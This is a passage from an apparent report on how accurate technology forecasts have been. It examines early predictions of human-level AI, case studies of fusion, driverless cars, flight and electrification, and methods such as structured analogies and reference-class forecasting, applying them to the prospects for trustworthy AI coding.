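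A hit rate also depends on which forecasts researchers include. Kott and Perconti considered only sources that made specific predictions for a suitable date, and they left out naval, air, nuclear, chemical and biological warfare. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14% figure is weak evidence about forecasts as long as Kott and Perconti's. Neither review counts the important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap because they think failing to foresee an enemy's weapon is as bad as predicting one that never arrives.

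A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 1981 exercise, which predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Coin tosses would get nine right on average and 13 or more about 5% of the time, so with so few predictions, 72% is only modest evidence of skill.

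In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser also points out that most old forecasting exercises were not compared with a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated people. He found the random-guess baseline used by Fye and colleagues unconvincing. Open Philanthropy paid members of that research group for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. That suits forecasts of new inventions but not, for example, a forecast of the population in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

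It is still unclear how quickly accuracy declines the further ahead experts forecast. Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his study of political judgement fell towards chance about five years ahead, but Muehlhauser found a smaller drop in the published scores than he had expected. In a later tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Neither result covers forecasts of technology decades ahead.

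### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts often give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast cost or performance, as Meng and colleagues found for energy technologies. The same problem appears outside technology. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that experts were 75% sure of. The paper also notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated, and that the frequency and kind of feedback people get affect their overconfidence. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone predicting a technology 20 years ahead may never get useful feedback.

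One proposed remedy is to go back and forth between technical specialists and people who understand adoption and public policy, combining their judgements. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is promising because the usual ranges are too narrow, but wider ranges are not necessarily better calibrated. For trustworthy coding, this method would mean asking AI researchers and also, for example, people who know how banks approve software and who pays when it fails.

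### Predictions of human-level AI before 2012

Some famous early predictions about AI were much too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion 40 years after the prediction. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years.

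In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but others, including the consultancy Arthur D. Little, still repeat the prediction.

Most of their colleagues were less optimistic. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. One question asked how many years it would be until a computing system showed intelligence at an adult human level. The answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts.

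*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median forecast for adult human intelligence in Michie's poll as 50 years, or 2022. That is longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of the later surveys Grace knew of. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Whether 2022 was too early depends on what counts as adult human intelligence, which Michie's article does not define.

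Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the most cited analysis of early AI predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions classified as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Expert predictions were often 50 years apart, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

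Only 12 of 55 predictions of when AI would arrive fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An expert who gave detailed reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and several people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

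Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. Researchers trying to build general AI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". These percentages don't show which group is more accurate, because nobody could yet check most of the dates.

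AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the database with duplicates and entries not really about general AI removed, which left only 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers, but these groups had only 13 and 16 members. Public statements tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them.

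The original database made this problem worse by counting each survey as a single prediction, which gave Michie's poll, with 63 answers on this question, the same weight as one journalist's guess. The database contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so the belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic depends heavily on a few people who chose to speak publicly.

### Whether experts who were too early before are too early now

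People often argue that current experts are probably predicting human-level AI too early, because AI experts have always done so. Some evidence supports this. The six earliest predictions that AI Impacts analysed all put human-level AI less than the median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Simon and Minsky understood the technology of their day as well as anyone, but they could not tell how much work remained.

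However, until a milestone arrives, every forecast that has come due must have been too early. Suppose 100 experts each name a different year from 2000 to 2099, and the milestone arrives in 2050. At the end of 2019, 20 forecasts have come due and all were too early, so experts seem to be consistently too early. But of the full 100 forecasts, 50 were too early, 49 were too late and one was right, so the group had almost no bias.

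This also weakens one of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. They found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others, often placing AI around 20 years ahead. But a prediction made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012. The failed predictions had to be fairly short-range or very old, so a current 20-year forecast will resemble them whether or not it is right.

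Experts on other technologies don't always err in that direction either. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. The wind and battery experts discussed earlier expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did.

Even if past expert forecasts really were too optimistic, current ones may not be if the rate of progress has changed. Suppose a milestone requires ten doublings of some ability, and experts expect each to take two years. Over the first 12 years, each doubling takes four years instead, so only three are complete. A critic might therefore double the experts' estimate for the remaining seven, from 14 years to 28. But if doublings now take six months, the milestone is only three and a half years away. The experts' estimate is then too pessimistic, and the critic's correction makes it worse.

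Armstrong and Sotala distinguish milestones that need steady work from those that need new ideas, which are much harder to date. They note that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because they know insight is unpredictable. If human-level AI depends on a new idea, the failure of earlier forecasts does not show how far away it is.

Forecasters also no longer seem to just say "20 years". Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Cotra, whose forecast for 2026 appeared earlier, has underestimated AI progress more than once.

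But people who expect delays can fairly ask for evidence that the relevant rate has changed. Simon could also point to recent progress when he predicted the future of computer chess, because he and his colleagues had written one of the first programs to prove theorems shortly before. Unlike today's forecasters of AI coding, he had no measured trend. However, faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete brings trustworthy code closer only if dependability also improves, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it has improved more slowly than accuracy.

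Forecasts of adoption need even more caution, because Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

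## What fusion, driverless cars, flight and electrification show about long-running technologies

People who expect AI to arrive late often compare it to fusion or driverless cars, while people who expect it to arrive sooner than experts predict prefer the Wright brothers or the splitting of the atom. These cases can show what slowed or sped up each technology and whether AI is in the same position, but because they are hand-picked, they can't show how often technologies arrive late.

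### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1971, the physicist Richard Post predicted that fusion power would have its first applications in the 1980s and be economically viable by 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave a more careful forecast, in which the date depended on funding. It set out five levels of effort and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor, a working power station that companies could copy.

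| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Possibly never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Levels II to IV cost nearly the same in total. ERDA's planners assumed that the reactor would cost roughly $15 billion whether the government spent the money quickly or slowly. They also expected the timing to depend on the experiments. At level III, they expected the reactor as early as 1995 if the experiments went well and as late as 2005 if they went badly.

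The government spent much less than that. Yearly figures in the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* add up to about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars for magnetic fusion between 1978 and 1998, or 30% of the level III total. From 1978 to 1982, spending was 93% of what level II required, but by 1990 it had dropped to 28%.

The cuts had more to do with the end of the energy crisis than with disappointing experiments. The Department of Energy (1985) explained that fusion was still desirable but less urgent. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recalls that Congress wrote the 1976 plan into law in 1980 but nobody carried it out. The plan called for a series of ever larger machines, and the United States built only the first, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. (A tokamak uses magnets to hold hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped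 chamber.) In 1995, Congress gave the programme 40% less than the department requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

Many fusion researchers conclude that fusion is late because governments never funded it adequately. Steger (2021) quotes the physicist Steven Cowley, who told the *New Yorker* that US spending had been close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there."

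The budgets support part of this claim. ERDA's dates depended on funding that never came, so they were never properly tested. The same is true of later forecasts. In 1990, an official panel set 2025 as the target for a demonstration reactor, assuming that the budget would almost double by 1996. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that a 1995 presidential panel also considered 2025 reasonable if the necessary funds were available.

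But the money might not have produced a reactor on time, because the large machines that governments did pay for also fell short or ran late. Designers of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor hoped it would reach breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much power as the heating puts in. Its best run, in 1994, released about 11 megawatts of fusion power for 40 megawatts of heating.

The National Ignition Facility, which compresses fuel pellets with lasers, is a better test because money was less of a constraint. Its budget came from nuclear weapons research, and from 1996 the government spent more on laser fusion than on magnetic fusion. In 2004, Dean reported that the facility was aiming for ignition in about 2010. Ignition means that the reaction releases more energy than the lasers deliver. The facility achieved it in December 2022, about twelve years late. The fuel released about 3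 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2, but running the lasers took about 300 megajoules of electricity. The Congressional Research Service also notes that each ignition lasted less than a nanosecond, and that a power plant might have to repeat the process ten times a second.

ITER is also late. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building this giant tokamak in France. Experiments were originally due to start in 2020, but Nuclear Engineering International now gives dates of 2034 for substantial research and 2039 for full operation. The cost has roughly doubled from the original $10 billion. Some of the delay was financial, since the partners could not agree to start construction in the 1990s, but the latest delay came from engineering. ITER's managers dropped a planned 2025 start because the machine would have had known defects, and they also replaced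 the beryllium in its inner wall with tungsten.

Dean argues that a smaller machine proposed around 1990 would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built it. He may be right, but he is not neutral, because he chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan. He also writes that in the 1950s, long before the cuts, hot fuel proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped. Underfunding probably explains much of fusion's delay, but not all of it.

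Construction is now going better. ITER's engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that they added the seventh in late November 2026 and plan to finish installing the sections by the middle of 2027. The goal, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds. ITER will not generate electricity even if it achieves this.

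Private companies give much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has set 2027 as its target for releasing more energy than it puts into its fuel, and in August 2026 it announced another $1 billion of investment, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Pacific Fusion plans a demonstration plant by 2030 that produces more energy than the whole facility uses. In a 2025 industry survey, most companies expected a commercially viable plant by 2035.

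Companies have an incentive to give investors early dates, but their forecasts are specific enough to score within a few years. Sceptics have also made a good forecast. When fusion budgets were near their peak, the US government's auditor warned Congress not to rely on fusion for the country's near-term or mid-term energy needs (GAO, 1979).

Like fusion developers, AI developers build ever larger and more expensive systems without knowing in advance what each will be able to do. However, a fusion machine that falls slightly short of breakeven produces no net energy to sell, whereas customers pay for AI models that are far from what their developers ultimately want.

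### Driverless cars

In 2009, Google started the driverless-car project that became Waymo. In 2012, its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2015 that full autonomy was about two years away. In 2016, Ford promised a taxi without a steering wheel by 2021, and John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019, Musk forecast that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

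Whether these forecasts were wrong depends on the milestone. In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat, so a forecast of a driverless taxi service by 2020 would have been right. Zimmer's five-year forecast about most Lyft rides is already off by a factor of at least two, because ten years have passed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

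Routine driving turned out to be much easier to automate than rare situations. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers can fix a fault like this once they know about it, but they also have to find the faults they don't yet know about.

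It also takes a huge amount of driving to show that a car is safe. If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company would therefore have to drive about 3/r miles without a death to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that the company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower rate. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

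A large fleet makes the problem much easier. Waymo's cars now drive 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in less than 17 months. But regulators and the public will accept a large fleet only after a small one has performed well, which helps explain why driverless services grew slowly for years and then quickly.

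Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, Herger (2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In October, Waymo expanded its service areas by nearly 250 square miles within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

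The safety record is good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Figures from California's regulator, which counts any contact, however slight, are consistent with this. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

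Hubbard's article also shows what still limits the service. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, which is about once every 200 miles and roughly 800 times for each collision. The cars are safe partly because they can stop and request help from staff, which Waymo has to pay for. They drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Waymo provided 50% more rides in September than a year earlier, but 3% fewer in the third quarter than in the second.

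AI coding agents also struggle with rare cases. An agent may handle familiar bugs well but misread an old payroll system with undocumented rules. A software company can still release such an agent early, as Waymo did with its cars, if it limits where the agent works and has people ready to step in. A forecaster should therefore ask how often a person has to help, as well as how often the system succeeds.

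### Flight and nuclear energy

Some experts have dismissed a technology just before it arrived. In October 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that powered flight might be a problem that people would never solve. He had earlier pointed out that as a flying machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than the wing area that lifts it. He thought a practical machine might need a new metal or a new force of nature. The same month, after the scientist Samuel Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* suggested that success might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight ten weeks later.

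Newcomb was right about weight, which still constrains aircraft designers. But he wrongly assumed that engines and structures could not improve enough to make small machines practical. He also knew little about the Wrights, who had tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides the year before.

Even the people developing a technology could badly misjudge when it would arrive. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season with a glider, he had told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flight in 1903.

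In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called getting power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew. Firing particles at atoms one by one used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more, the reaction would sustain itself, but Szilard did not know which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

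Neither breakthrough led quickly to a profitable industry. The first scheduled airline started in 1914 and lasted only a few months, and airlines struggled to make money from passengers alone until the DC-3 airliner entered service in 1936. Nuclear forecasts went from too pessimistic to too optimistic. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians disagree about whether he meant existing nuclear reactors or fusion. Farmer and Lafond found that nuclear electricity then became more expensive.

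Like Newcomb, a forecaster who studies only released coding models may not know what developers have already achieved, because AI companies often have stronger models that they have not released. Rutherford's mistake is harder to avoid because he missed a new idea, and Armstrong and Sotala think the timing of new ideas is much harder to predict than that of steady work. These two dismissals don't show that sceptics are usually wrong, since the auditors who warned about fusion in 1979 were right.

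### Electrification and "AI as Normal Technology"

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

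David attributes this delay of about four decades to the need to redesign factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

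The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But companies had little reason to tear down a sound old factory, and electricity from power stations had to become cheaper first. Architects and managers also had to learn to use the new layout.

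David was trying to explain why companies had been buying computers for years with little visible effect on national productivity. He suggested that the gains might take longer. American productivity growth did pick up around 1995, five years after his paper. This counts in favour of the comparison with electrification, although David had not given a date, and growth slowed again about a decade later.

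The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish advances in AI methods from products and from the use of those products. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, even if the methods improve quickly. One reason is that companies have to change how they work. Another is that where mistakes are dangerous, as with driverless cars, developers have to learn from real use, which they can expand only gradually.

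People who expect faster change have several replies. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to rebuild anything. They also think AI companies can use their own systems to speed up AI research long before the rest of the economy has adapted. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a sufficiently capable AI would be like a new remote employee, using the same email, documents and meetings as everyone else, so a company would not need to reorganise to use it.

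The first reply is strong for individual use but weaker for productivity. A programmer who tries an AI agent sees some benefit straight away, as did a factory owner who bought an electric motor. But if the company still has a person read every line the agent writes, all the agent's work depends on that reviewer, just as all the machines in a factory depended on the overhead shaft. To gain much more, the company has to change how it tests software and who is responsible for faults.

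Aschenbrenner's argument challenges the comparison more, because an electric motor could not help redesign the factory, whereas an AI agent could write the missing tests, document the old code and move it to a new system. Whether it can do this without constant supervision again depends on how dependable it is.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both groups agree that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of general intelligence, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They mainly disagree about how likely that is. The history of electricity can't resolve this disagreement, but it suggests that AI systems will take years to show their full economic effect if they still need people to organise the work around them.

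### Features that separate fast cases from slow ones

The technologies differ in five features that plausibly affected how quickly they developed. There are too few cases for the table below to show how much each feature matters, and it doesn't show whether comparisons like this make forecasts more accurate.

| | Fusion | Driverless cars | Early flight | Factory electrification | AI coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
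| **One trial** | A new machine takes years and can cost billions | One drive is cheap, but proof of safety takes millions of miles | A glide took under a minute | A redesigned factory took years | Minutes or hours, but a new model takes months |
| **Partial product** | Almost none | Driver assistance, taxis in limited areas | Few buyers at first | Lighting, single motors | Code suggestions, supervised agents |
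| **Price of an error** | Damage and long delays | Deaths | The pilot's life | Lost production | From a failed test to lost data |
| **Physical construction** | Very heavy | Cars, sensors and depots | Light at first | Heavy | Light for users, heavy for developers |
| **Regulation** | Nuclear licensing | City and state permits | Almost none | Moderate | Little for most software |

Cheap, fast trials seem to have mattered a lot. The Wrights spent about $1,000 and could change a wing and test it again within days. Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, but he launched his full-size machine only twice, and it crashed both times. Fusion researchers may wait a decade or more to test their theory on the next machine.

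Coding agents are closer to the Wrights' gliders than to driverless cars, because they can go through many trials quickly. By the same calculation used for driverless cars, a company needs about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Enough copies of the agent running at once could finish those tasks in a day. But if a person has to spend half an hour checking each result, the checking would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Trials are therefore quick only when tests can judge the results automatically. The 3,000 tasks also have to resemble the work that the agent will do later.

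Companies that can sell a partial product earn money and collect examples of failure before the technology is finished. Fusion companies depend on investors and governments, whose interest can fade, as it did in the 1980s. Companies have sold AI coding tools since 2022, when the best ones could do little more than complete a few lines of code. These sales make AI coding less likely to stall for lack of funds, as fusion did, although much of the investment in AI also depends on investors' expectations.

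The clearest difference between driverless cars and AI coding is probably how much harm an error can do. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company never recovered. A software team can try an agent's code on a copy of the system, release it to 1% of customers and undo the change if something breaks. These precautions don't help with errors that nobody notices, such as a security hole that an attacker finds a year later, or with actions that can't be undone.

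Physical construction slows the development of AI more than its adoption. Companies need new data centres and power supplies to train and run larger models, but a customer can switch to a better coding model in an afternoon. Factory owners who wanted to electrify had to wait until their old buildings wore out. Many companies face a similar obstacle in old software that few employees understand, because replacing it with AI is risky even though it requires no construction.

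Regulators have sometimes sped up projects. In August 2026, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion, which raised the number of counties in its filings from five to 18. ITER (2026) reports that the French nuclear safety authority agreed to exempt the reactor's main vessel from rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. Most software needs no such permission, so a shop can simply let an agent rewrite its website. Software for aircraft or medical devices has to meet strict standards of evidence, so AI coding will probably spread there more like driverless cars, with regulators granting narrow permissions and widening them as the track record grows.

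## Whether analogies and reference classes improve forecasts

Forecasters often reason from similar past cases, but in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) found very few tests of whether this makes forecasts more accurate. They suspected that people usually think of one case that supports what they already expect and then stop looking, so they designed a procedure that makes experts consider more cases and tried it on real conflicts.

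### Structured analogies

The administrator of the procedure writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes, and then recruits experts likely to know of similar cases. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can. For each analogy, they list its similarities to the situation and its differences, rate the overall similarity from 0 to 10, and mark the listed outcome closest to what happened. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong's rule was to take the outcome of the analogy the expert had rated most similar.

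They used eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over water from a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised one. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| Forecasts | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | 28% | – |
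| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Experts with two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but eight is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would favour analogies by this much about 4% of the time, and would produce a gap this large in either direction about 9% of the time. Removing the water dispute alone reduces the average advantage from 14 percentage points to about 10.

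The 60% figure is the most likely to mislead, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted experts who could not think of any analogy as unaided. Someone who can recall two similar disputes, one from personal experience, may simply understand such disputes better. If so, the procedure partly works by finding the right experts. Choosing experts by ordinary credentials would not have found them, since those with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

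The fixed rule also seems to have helped. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those predictions were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies produced correct predictions 45% of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference to accuracy.

There is less evidence from other subjects. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study of sales promotions in which a similar method did no better than an experienced buyer. Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) tried structured analogies on government policies with people of moderate expertise in *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*. Their samples were small, and they wanted a further test with experts.

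### Reference-class forecasting for large projects

None of the eight conflicts required experts to predict a date, but Green and Armstrong also retell a story about predicting how long a project will take. Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team in Israel on a new school curriculum. The team members expected to prepare their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He replied that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

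They also describe a 1994 experiment in which 123 people predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were about twice as likely to finish before the date they predicted.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a method for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he calls it reference-class forecasting and reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) summarises the overruns he wanted to correct. Across 258 transport projects in 20 countries, average costs exceeded estimates by 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. These figures exclude inflation and measure overruns against the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

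Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures* shows the steps for a railway. The planner collects 195 comparable past projects from France, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, and plots how far each exceeded its budget. The client decides how much risk of a further overrun to accept, and the planner then reads from the plot how much to add to the estimate.

Suppose there were only ten past projects. One came in 5% under budget, one was exactly on budget, and the others ran over by 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 50%, 70%, 100% and 130%. If the new railway is estimated at $1 billion, adding the median overrun of 37.5% gives a budget of $1.375 billion, which has about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten projects overran by 70% or less, so a client who wants 80% confidence needs $1.7 billion.

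Flyvbjerg's averages are strong evidence that planners' estimates were too low, but weaker evidence that the correction works. That depends on whether new projects go wrong about as often and as badly as old ones, and on how people respond to the larger budget. A contractor who knows that the budget includes an extra 70% may find ways to spend it.

### Why these results carry over only partly to invention

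Engineers know that they can build a railway, and the reference class contains many finished ones, but nobody has invented human-level AI, so there are no completed cases of the same kind. Overruns are also measured as a percentage of a plan, and inventors of something new often don't have a detailed enough plan to measure against. If Kahneman's team had counted only completed curricula, they would have estimated the duration well but missed the 40% chance of never finishing.

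In the conflict experiment, experts predicted people's decisions, such as whether to strike or accept an offer, from a short list of options. An inventor also has to discover whether something is physically or mathematically possible. The experiment gives some reason to ask experts for several analogies and derive the forecast by rule, but it does not show that the answer will be right 46% of the time or how many years to add to a technology forecast.

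Reference-class forecasting is much better suited to adoption. A bank that wants to replace an old payroll system with AI-written code will have a budget and a schedule, and it can look at how late similar projects at other companies ran and how many were abandoned. If AI agents do much of the work, those records may overstate the delays in programming but still help predict delays in approvals, staff training and moving the data.

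### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend also wants to know how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 historical trends for sudden jumps, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100.

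*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a substantial jump in 20 of its 38 trends and a large one in 15. But the trend before the jump was often so short or erratic that a surprising new record meant little. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from an established trend. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraphs, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons.

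The 38 trends are not a random sample. AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps, so it treats the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. Its researchers followed no formal procedure for choosing among them and had not finished investigating about fifty.

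Even then, the rate depends on whether one counts by year or by data point. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend's history, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. For a coding benchmark on which some model sets a new record every month, the first figure implies a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, and the second implies about 16%. Much of the historical data comes from centuries when little changed, so the yearly rate is probably too low for a fast-moving field. The rate per data point is also an imperfect guide, because monthly records are usually much smaller steps than the ones in AI Impacts' data.

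How far a technology appears to be ahead of its time also depends on the measure and the assumed trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead for a short message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically (faster than exponentially), as the data suggest.

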